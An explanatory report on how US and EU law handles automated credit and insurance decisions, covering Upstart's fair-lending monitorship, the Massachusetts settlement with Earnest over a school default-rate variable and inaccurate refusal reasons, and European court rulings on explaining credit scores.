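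The campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, negotiated with Upstart, and in December 2020 all three agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor. No regulator had ordered the monitoring, and Relman Colfax did not decide whether Upstart had broken the law.

Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores and started using graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of the changes, so its reports cannot show whether the campaign group's original criticism was right.

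The monitor found no likely proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, and no gap in interest rates above its threshold for further investigation. But Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. There were smaller approval gaps for women and, in the later data, for Hispanic applicants. The public reports omit the exact ratios.

National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company calling the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". That may well be the cause, but disparate impact law could still require Upstart to reduce the gap if another model met the company's needs with a smaller one.

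### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Different models can be about equally accurate overall and still approve different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calls this "model multiplicity" and explains that some of these models will disadvantage a protected group more than other models do. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases and that businesses should make reasonable efforts to find it.

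Relman Colfax has had less encouraging results. The alternative models it finds often do somewhat worse on the accuracy measure chosen by the company that built the original model, because the company designed that model to do well on that measure. Whether a suitable alternative exists then depends on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

Lenders differ in how thoroughly they search for fairer models. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the original. Others searched much less thoroughly, and one complained that regulators offered "no concrete, crispy, guidance".

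For Upstart, the monitor tried many combinations of the existing inputs, adjusted the model's settings, and recorded the accuracy and approval ratios of each resulting model. It rejected most of them and concentrated on two.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
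| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. Upstart's error score varied with the test data, and the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points. Only Model 2, not Model 4, was within that range. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended using the same approach for future versions.

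Upstart refused to accept the 10-point range. An invented example shows why. Suppose the existing model has error scores of 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of loans, and the alternative scores 94, 104 and 114 on the same sets. Under the monitor's method, the alternative is acceptable because the 4-point difference is small compared with the normal variation. Upstart would compare the two models on each set and conclude that the alternative is consistently worse.

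Upstart's method is better for detecting a real difference in accuracy, but the monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter in practice. In one test, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor treated this result cautiously, partly because it had used some of the later data to design the alternative.

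Another objection to the monitor's range is that it measures how uncertain the accuracy estimate is, not how much accuracy the business needs. If the monitor had used 15 test results, as Upstart does, instead of 5, the range would have shrunk to about 5 points without any change in the business. Model 2 would still have qualified, but only narrowly. Upstart also argued that its investors are very sensitive to accuracy, and a 3.6% fall in their expected profit is not obviously trivial. But that estimate assumes the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and the monitor found signs that the model predicted too many defaults.

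A more serious problem with Upstart's standard is that few alternatives will ever meet it, because they must equal the existing model on the measure that model was built to maximise. A lender could search for alternatives before every update and never have to change anything. The monitor acknowledged that a court might still side with Upstart, since neither courts nor agencies had set a threshold.

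The monitoring ended in March 2024 with this question unresolved. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) nevertheless notes that Upstart had adopted nearly all of the recommendations. Upstart now searches for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. It developed a new search method but, citing costs, planned to use it for disparate impact only when the ratio falls below 0.80. The monitor did not check Upstart's claims about how well the method works.

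Upstart gave the monitor more access than most companies would, but protecting its trade secrets still made the work much slower than a regulator's confidential testing. The monitor first searched using a copy built to imitate the model, and promising results then had to be confirmed in Upstart's own system. For part of the review, the monitor saw generic labels instead of the inputs' names, so it could not use common sense to judge which inputs looked suspicious.

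US regulators now have less reason to make such searches under federal credit law because the CFPB has dropped disparate impact. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and other lending not tied to housing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may disagree with the agency's reading of the law.

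### Why one refusal can have two sets of reasons

Even a lender that treats everyone lawfully must work out which reasons to put in an adverse action notice. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons still applies. With a simple points system, the lender can compare an applicant's points for each factor with those of people who only just passed. A complex model may not give separate points, so the lender has to divide the score among the factors some other way.

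Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The method starts with the profile of an approved applicant and replaces one factor at a time with the rejected applicant's value, recording how much the risk score rises at each step. Because the size of each step can depend on the order, the method averages each factor's results over every possible order to get its Shapley value. The factors with the largest values become the reason codes.

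Suppose a lender rejects Owen, who has missed payments, many recent credit applications, a short credit history and high card use. The missed payments add 3 points to his risk score and the recent applications add 2.5. The short history and high card use add 4 points, but only in combination. The Shapley method splits those 4 points equally between the two factors. Another reasonable method measures how much Owen's score would improve if he corrected only one factor.

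| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement from correcting only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the Shapley method lists missed payments and recent applications, while the other method lists short credit history and high card use. Both describe the model correctly. But if the card balance on Owen's credit report is wrong, the Shapley notice gives him no reason to check it. The other method, however, fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

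The reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant also depend on whom it compares the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared rejected applicants with two groups of people who had narrowly passed: a broad sample, and those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching between the groups changed the main reason for 32% of rejected applicants.

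In one case, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Compared with the broad sample, the overdue account contributed 1.87 to the gap in risk scores, while card borrowing contributed −0.07, so it slightly helped. The similar applicants had all missed payments too, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, card borrowing contributed 1.14 and the overdue account only 0.61. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large, and real credit records might give a different overall figure. Still, both comparisons used people who had just passed, as Regulation B suggests, and the applicant and the model were the same in both.

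Testing the explanations may not resolve the disagreement. One test keeps only the factors named in the notice and checks whether the model still rejects the applicant. Another removes those factors and checks whether the result improves. If either of two factors is enough for a rejection and the notice names only one, the notice passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three common tests can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three.

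The legal purpose of a notice is to tell applicants why they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that lenders should compare them with someone near the passing score rather than with an exceptionally strong applicant. They find no equally clear answer on how to divide an effect that two factors produce together.

If an investigator recalculates the reason for a refusal and gets a different one, this does not prove that the lender's notice was false. The lender first has to disclose its method, its comparison group and the version of the model it used. If the same calculation then gives a different reason, the lender has to explain the discrepancy. A reason is wrong under any method if it is based on information the model never received or on a score that played no part in the decision.

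## What did Massachusetts find inside an automated student lender?

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, that the company had used a rule that automatically rejected many non-citizens regardless of their finances, and that it had given some rejected applicants false reasons for the decision. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to change how it lends.

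The settlement is an assurance of discontinuance, which a firm files in court to accept duties without admitting a violation. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking state or federal law. No judge tested the evidence, and the state must not disclose Earnest's confidential records.

Neither the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* nor its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), identifies a complaint that led to the case against Earnest, and none appears to be on public record. The nearest public challenge came in February 2020, when the five senators who questioned Upstart also wrote to Earnest. No known document connects their letter to the case, and the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations* criticised the lending criteria of two other companies, not Earnest's.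 The case still helps show what a complaint might uncover, because the settlement describes Earnest's internal workings in unusual detail, including the contents of a menu in its database.

### Three stages and an automatic refusal

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest generally processed an application in three stages: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, which are minimum requirements an applicant must meet to avoid automatic refusal. Earnest's models also produced a score used to recommend whether to approve the applicant and at what interest rate.

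Until 30 June 2023, one knockout rule refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card. The rule applied at the prescreen stage, before the applicant submitted a full application. It would have refused an engineer on a work visa with a high salary and a spotless credit record. As with Upstart's system, a test of the risk score alone would have missed this rule.

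Earnest had disclosed this requirement in a March 2020 letter to the senators, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Appendix* (2020), which listed citizenship or eligible permanent residence among the company's conditions for refinancing. Regulation B allows lenders to consider immigration status when they assess their rights and remedies for getting repaid, so Earnest could have argued that it is harder to collect a debt from someone who may have to leave the country. The state objected that Earnest used its rule to refuse people without assessing their ability to repay. It alleged only that the rule created a "risk" of unequal outcomes by national origin, which is a weaker claim than that they had occurred.

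Applicants can challenge such rules themselves. In 2024 MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organisation, sued the refinancing company GradFin on behalf of Roberto Roca Hernandez, who was temporarily protected from deportation under the federal DACA programme. He alleged that GradFin had prevented him from refinancing because he was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. MALDEF (2026) reports that GradFin denied the allegations and that the two sides settled on confidential terms. There seems to be no similar public lawsuit against Earnest.

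### The school default rate

Earnest's refinancing model also used the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college. It is the percentage of former students with certain federal loans who default within three years, counting the year they start repaying. If 500 former students started repaying in 2019 and 60 of them had defaulted by the end of 2021, the rate would be 12%.

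Earnest's model was originally a scorecard, although the press release presents the case as one about artificial intelligence. The scorecard was a table of points, with variables and weights that Earnest's staff chose because they expected them to predict default. Until 13 September 2017, the school default rate contributed some of each applicant's points. Earnest's weights are not public, so the figures below are invented. They show how the school default rate could decide the outcome for Denise, an applicant who needs 70 points to pass.

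| Factor | Denise's points | Average for people who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 28 |
| Credit history | 22 | 22 |
| Savings | 14 | 13 |
| School default rate | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 68 | 72 |

Denise's college is the only factor on which she does worse than the applicants who barely passed. With the same finances but a degree from a college with fewer defaults, she could have scored 73 and got the loan.

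The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. It did not publish the size of the gap or how it measured it. But the allegation is plausible, because regulators had found the same problem elsewhere. The CFPB warned in 2012 that minority students are concentrated at colleges with higher default rates. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took action against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient Solutions for using the rate to price student loans. Earnest launched its refinancing product the following year and still used the rate. By 2025 Earnest was a wholly owned subsidiary of Navient, according to a letter to senators from the company's general counsel (Sheldon, 2025).

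A federal lawsuit gives an idea of how large the effect can be. SouthEast Bank, in Tennessee, refused to refinance loans for graduates of any college whose default rate was above the national average. In *United States of America v. SouthEast Bank* (2025), which began with a referral from the FDIC, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that this cutoff excluded up to 84.4% of majority-Black colleges but never more than 21.14% of others. The cutoff changed from year to year. Someone who graduated in 2016 from Tuskegee University, a historically Black college, could apply between October 2017 and September 2018 but not before or after. The figures don't apply directly to Earnest, which used the rate as one of several inputs, not as a cutoff.

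The Justice Department points out that high college default rates usually come from students who never finished their degrees. Earnest's letter to the senators said that its refinancing customers had to be graduates, students within six months of graduating, or parents, so the rate largely measured the behaviour of people who could not have become its customers. A lender could argue that the rate still reflects the value of a college's degrees, and the CFPB accepted in 2012 that the two may be correlated. The rate might also have improved the model's predictions, but the state alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables it chose predicted default.

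Dropping the variable did not make approval rates equal across colleges. From April 2019 to January 2020, Earnest approved 64.2% of refinancing applicants from colleges with a large share of minority students and 73.5% of applicants from other colleges. The ratio is 0.87, slightly below the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart. However, Earnest's figures group applicants by college, not by their own race. Earnest attributed the gap to applicants' incomes and credit records. It gave no figures from before September 2017, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the change made.

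### How false reasons reached applicants

When Earnest's employees rejected an applicant manually, they had to choose one to three reasons from a preset drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the reasons they needed, including some of the education variables that the models used, such as the school default rate, the college's rank or the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another, and Earnest could then send the applicant a notice giving that reason.

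In Denise's case, an accurate notice would have named the school default rate, the only factor on which she fell short. An employee who couldn't find it in the menu might have chosen "insufficient savings", although Denise had more points for savings than people who passed. She would then have had no reason to suspect that her college had counted against her, and so no reason to complain about discrimination. False notices can therefore reduce complaints about the practices they conceal.

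Earnest also used a separate model to generate reasons for refusals, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The company then sent the application to an employee, who had to supply a reason without knowing why the lending model had refused it. The employee could look for weaknesses in the applicant's file, but if the file showed both high debts and a short credit history, the employee could not tell which had mattered and might give the correct reason only by chance.

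These failures are simpler than the disagreements between methods of dividing up a score. An investigator could detect the problem with the menu without understanding the model, by comparing the model's inputs with the reasons available on the same date. If an input was missing from the menu, no employee could have recorded it as a reason. To find the guesses, the investigator would look for refusals where the software had left the reason blank and an employee had filled it in.

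Massachusetts alleged that choosing substitute reasons made the notices inaccurate "in some instances", but it did not publish how many.

SouthEast's applicants also had to select their college from a drop-down menu, which left out colleges above the cutoff. Anyone who tried to continue without choosing one saw the message "Please select a school from the list". The Justice Department alleged that the bank was in effect refusing applicants from the excluded colleges without telling them why. While the policy was in force, more than 44,000 people created an account and verified their email address but got no further. Some probably gave up for other reasons, and the complaint does not estimate how many came from excluded colleges.

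### Missing tests and missing records

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But according to the state, ordinary underwriters could override the model on approvals and interest rates until 2018. Their guidance listed five pages of factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, on the theory that the job predicted a high income.

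Earnest had no written policy for deciding these exceptions and did not routinely record how underwriters decided them. In internal messages, employees discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. The state alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different results. Rerunning those applications through the model would not explain the difference, because it would reproduce only the original score, not the underwriter's reason for departing from it. The messages are evidence of the problem, but they are unlikely to identify everyone it affected.

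The effects of these decisions may have lasted beyond 2018. The state alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, a product launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If underwriters had favoured certain careers, a model that imitated them could learn the same preference and apply it to every applicant. The settlement does not mention any test that showed this happened.

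The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked the fairness of its underwriters' manual decisions. Company policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received any.

Earnest told the senators in 2020 that its compliance team used "transactional testing" to look for discrimination in any decision that involved human judgement. The state alleged that Earnest had done no such testing of manual underwriting. These statements can both be true only if they refer to different periods, which is possible because the state gave no dates for this allegation.

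Earnest also told the senators that the only education data in its main refinancing model was the type of degree. This was consistent with the company having dropped the school default rate in 2017. The senators had asked how Earnest "uses" education data, and its answer did not mention that it had once used the rate. Massachusetts, which investigated under its consumer protection law, could also describe the older version of the model.

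Massachusetts treated Earnest's failure to test its model as an unfair business practice under state consumer protection law, although a failure to test is not itself discrimination. The state reasoned partly that Earnest had advertised its technology and customers could reasonably expect the company to use it lawfully. In April 2024, the Attorney General had issued an advisory stating that existing consumer protection law applies to AI. Earnest could have objected that much of the alleged conduct predated the advisory by several years, and the state would presumably have answered that the advisory only explained existing law. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether deploying an untested model is unlawful without proof that it discriminated.

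### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest had to pay the $2.5 million to the state within 30 days of the court filing. The Attorney General may give some of it to consumers but does not have to, although the Massachusetts Legislature's *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice* allows such settlements to include restitution. Earnest does not have to reconsider old applications or correct old notices. The settlement omits the number of people affected by the alleged practices, so it is hard to judge whether the payment was large or small.

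Earnest must test its lending models and knockout rules for fairness every year and define events that trigger extra tests. The settlement's examples are a new or updated model, credible concerns from employees, and changes in regulatory guidance or industry practice. Customer complaints are not among them. Employees were better placed than customers to notice the alleged problems, and Earnest must let them report concerns about bias to a new oversight team without repercussions.

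The record-keeping terms are the most detailed, and could serve as a pattern for AI developers too.

| Subject | What Earnest must record |
|---|---|
| Each lending model | Training algorithm, training and test data, parameters, dates in use, results of fairness tests |
| Each knockout rule | Features considered, thresholds, dates in use, results of fairness tests |
| Each application | Inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, approval or refusal, any price offered, later repayment history if the applicant took the loan |

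With these records, an investigator could reconstruct a refusal and see whether Earnest had followed the model's result. The records required for each application do not include the reasons sent to the applicant, but Earnest must separately be able to check the accuracy of every reason in every notice. It must also have methods to ensure that its lending models are interpretable.

Earnest must document all its lending decisions, including manual ones, and keep the records for four years, rather than the 25 months Regulation B requires. Even four years may be too short, because Earnest stopped using the school default rate almost eight years before the settlement. Under a four-year rule, it could have deleted the last affected records in September 2021.

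The settlement bans Earnest from using the school default rate, a college's rank or the old immigration rule. Within 330 days of the filing, Earnest must also review its own compliance, correct any problems and report to the state. It must then send annual reports for three years. It may hire an outside reviewer but doesn't have to. The settlement does not require anyone to publish the reports, but the state can demand raw data on Massachusetts customers to check them.

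### Whether the state could bring the same case now

The allegations about the school default rate and the immigration rule relied partly on disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a ground the CFPB has since dropped from its credit rules. Fair housing groups and two companies sued in May 2026 to overturn the change, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The two sides will not finish their written arguments until January 2027, and appeals are likely.

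On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second challenge in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless one of these lawsuits succeeds, or a court reads the Act differently from the CFPB, a state that brought a similar case would probably have to base its disparate impact claims on its own law. This would not affect the allegations about false reasons, and Earnest remains bound by its promises in the settlement.

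## When must a European firm explain an automated credit refusal?

People in the European Union can ask a firm to explain a credit refusal if a computer system made the decision on its own. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data, so it also covers refusals of phone contracts, energy supply and jobs. European applicants usually have to ask for detailed reasons, whereas US lenders have to send an adverse action notice after a refusal.

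Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for an employee to step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

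Article 15(1)(h) lets people find out whether a firm has made this kind of decision about them. The firm must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. It must publish similar information without being asked, usually in a privacy policy, but a policy written for all customers cannot explain one person's refusal. The word "logic" left room for argument because it could mean the firm's general method or the reasons for a particular result.

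### When a credit score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it harder to say who should explain a refusal. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number, and the lender may not know how the agency calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The legal commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen* explains that SCHUFA calculated an applicant's score, and a bank employee who formally made the decision relied heavily on it. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines what the lender does.

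If a phone company rejects everyone who scores below 50, a credit agency that gives an applicant 46 has in effect decided that she will not get a contract, so it must be able to explain the score. If the phone company's staff also read payslips and often accepted people with low scores, the agency could reasonably deny that it had made the decision.

The applicant must also be able to point to an actual decision. In Austria, a man asked a credit agency in 2021 to explain its automated decision-making. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score, and it could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court ruled in his favour, but Austria's highest administrative court overturned that ruling in June 2026. It held that the possibility of such a refusal was not enough, and the lower court had not established that the company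 made such a decision about him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). This condition is hard to meet because an online shop can leave out a payment option without telling the customer that a score was the reason.

### The Berlin and Hamburg fines

A Berlin bank offered a credit card through an online form that asked about income, occupation and personal details. Its algorithm combined the answers with data from other sources and rejected a customer who had a good credit score and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about scoring. He complained to the Berlin data protection authority, which fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023. The authority later wrote that the bank had refused to give him comprehensible reasons (BlnBDI, 2024).

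Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP) published an English account of the case, *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, although Berlin's authority, not the federal one, imposed the fine. According to this account, a bank must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons, including the data and factors behind the decision and the criteria for refusal. The Berlin authority found breaches of Articles 15 and 22 and of the GDPR's general duty of transparency. It took into account the bank's high turnover and the fact that the bank had deliberately designed its application and information process this way.

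In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company's system had rejected credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit standing, and that the company did not answer them adequately when they asked for reasons. The company then improved its process and cooperated extensively, so the authority reduced the fine considerably, and the company accepted it. The authority did not publish the company's answers or the fine it would otherwise have imposed.

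Both fines were far below the legal maximum but large for these authorities. The Hamburg fine was nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines the authority had imposed that year. The Berlin fine was more than half of that authority's total for 2023. *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024) confirms that the bank had paid it.

The authorities punished these companies for failing to explain the refusals, and did not find that the refusals themselves were wrong. Turning down a customer with a good score and a high income is suspicious, but the bank might have had a lawful reason, such as the customer's large existing debts. It might also have received incorrect data from another company, and the customers could not tell which explanation was right.

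### A phone contract for €10 a month

In an Austrian case, the CJEU had to decide what a proper explanation contains. A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

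The agency had disclosed a score to CK and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had already met its duty, even though the agency had given her no new information since the ruling.

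CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The disclosures the expert listed would have let CK check the score almost as an investigator would.

| What the expert wanted disclosed | What CK could have done with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex | Look for errors |
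| The mathematical formula | See how the data produced a score |
| The value she received for each factor | Recalculate her own score |
| The ranges within which different data received the same value | See whether a small change would have mattered |
| Scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Test the formula on other results |

The Vienna court had good reason to want this much detail. The information the agency gave CK, including her score, suggested very good credit, but the phone company had rejected her because the agency's assessment indicated that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month. The agency may have sent the company a different profile from the one it showed CK. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much an applicant is entitled to know, and whether she must be able to check that an explanation is true (Verwaltungsgericht Wien,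 2022).

### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. A firm cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

A firm also can't meet the duty just by sending a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the explanation CK should receive. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept something simpler, such as an account of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

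Suppose the phone company that requires a score of 50 rejects Lena, who scores 46. An unpaid €60 bill lowered her score by 6 points, and a recent house move lowered it by another 5. If the agency told Lena only that it considers payment history and address, she would learn almost nothing about her own case. A better answer would be that without the unpaid bill she would have scored 52, and the company would have accepted her. She would then know to dispute the bill if it was never hers.

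Like the method that measured how much Owen's score would improve if he corrected one factor, this approach can miss combinations of factors. If the bill and the move had each lowered Lena's score by only 3 points, removing either one would have left her with 49. The agency would have had to explain that removing both would have got her the contract.

The court also held that CK can obtain the profile the agency actually produced for the phone company, because it is her personal data. The agency must then explain how it reached that profile and why it differs from the score it gave her. But the court did not give her a general right to the materials she would need to verify the explanation herself. A false explanation does not satisfy the requirement to describe what the firm "actually applied", but it may take an authority or a court to discover that it is false.

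### Trade secrets as a defence

A firm can no longer withhold an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. If it believes explaining would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, so a judge might see the scores on the expert's list even if CK never does. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

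This arrangement lets authorities compare a firm's explanation with the model, as Upstart's monitor could partly do in the United States. It protects genuine secrets better than full disclosure would, but it creates extra work for authorities, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes. The judgment also doesn't specify how to balance the interests, so one authority could release a scoring model's weights while another withholds them.

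### What happened next in Austria

The Vienna court does not appear to have published a final ruling in CK's case. But within two weeks of the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that explanations must address the individual's case, and that it could fine firms that failed to comply.

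In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a similar complaint from December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the credit agency had claimed that it held no specific scores for the complainant, but it emerged during the case that the agency had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018 indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but despite repeated requests it did not specify its secrets or submit them for review. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

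The Austrian authority went further in another case that year, against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. In October 2023 a service company tried to sign a man up for electricity and gas. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier had automatically looked up his KSV1870 score. He complained with the help of the privacy group noyb.

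KSV1870 argued that it had only supplied information and that its exact calculation was a trade secret. The supplier said it received up to 10,000 applications a month, too many for staff to check, and argued that the refusal had not significantly affected the man because he had found another energy contract. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had violated his right not to be subject to an automated decision, but rejected his claim that the supplier had violated the same right. It also found that neither company had explained the decision properly.

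The authority gave both companies four weeks to explain which data determined the score, how much each item mattered and how it affected the result, in language an average person could understand. It also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions about him without his consent. The authority found the automated scoring itself unlawful, as well as the failure to explain it, but did not rule that the score was inaccurate.

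### Do explanations help applicants?

The best argument for a right to an explanation is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, and this was the CJEU's main reason for interpreting the right broadly. An applicant who knows what counted against her can correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. In *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Swiss banking law centre CDBF favours telling applicants how different data would have changed the result, which gives them something to act on without revealing the whole model. The centre thinks the CJEU's judgment may also influence the separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

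Critics could argue that a firm could comply with the rule without helping anyone. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on consumer law, says consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights each piece of data. It still calls the judgment a first step, because an agency that claims secrecy must now show this information to an authority.

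A firm could also choose a convenient explanation. Lena's agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed without the unpaid bill, and leave out that she would also have passed if she hadn't moved. She would then have no reason to ask whether it is fair to count a recent move against her. Some explanations are accurate but useless to the applicant, such as that she would have qualified if she were ten years older. Even a complete explanation of one refusal cannot show whether a model disadvantages women or an ethnic minority, because that requires data on many applicants.

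The energy customer's case supports both sides to some extent. Objecting got him a contract offer on different terms from the supplier and, later, a manual review by KSV1870 that improved his score. But the supplier's offer came nearly three months after the refusal, when he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. KSV1870 reviewed his score before anyone had given him a proper explanation, because he had threatened to sue over false or incomplete data. His case is therefore better evidence for the right to challenge a decision than for the right to an explanation.

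Explanations may be more useful to investigators than to the people who receive them. CK learned little about why she was turned down, but the agency's answer contradicted the refusal, which gave the Vienna court a reason to doubt the answer. When a firm has to explain its decision, the authority can check that explanation against the model and the records.

### Proposed changes to the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One was meant to clarify that firms can rely on Article 22's contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Companies like the energy supplier would no longer have to argue that their staff could not cope with the number of applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the current approach, which prohibits automated decisions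 with limited exceptions.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appeared to share some of these concerns. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to Article 22, but it doesn't cover every amendment.

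The European Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point, and the two institutions cannot begin negotiating the final text until it does. In December 2025 the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* that the negotiations would take at least two to three years. In the meantime, Articles 15 and 22 continue to apply in their existing form.

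## What have complaints about insurers' automated decisions revealed?

Lenders mostly use automated decisions to choose their customers. Insurers also use them after selling a policy, to decide which customers to check, which claims to question and when to stop paying. By then the customer has paid for cover and is relying on it, so a bad decision can harm her before she finds out about it.

### A cancelled car policy in Philadelphia

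A woman in West Philadelphia bought car insurance from GEICO, which reviews new customers during their first 60 days. A tool with AI features selected her for extra checks, and the company told her to send more documents or lose her policy. She believed she had sent them, but GEICO cancelled the policy without making clear that her documents were inadequate. She kept driving without knowing she was uninsured.

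Her complaint led the state's Attorney General to investigate, and the office's civil rights section reached an agreement with GEICO in May 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion* (2026) sets out the terms. New customers selected for review get an extra week to send documents and need one proof of residency instead of two, which can be a driving licence if its address matches the policy. GEICO must train its customer service staff in the new rules and follow the state insurance department's guidance on AI. GEICO did not admit breaking the law, and the announcement mentions no fine or compensation.

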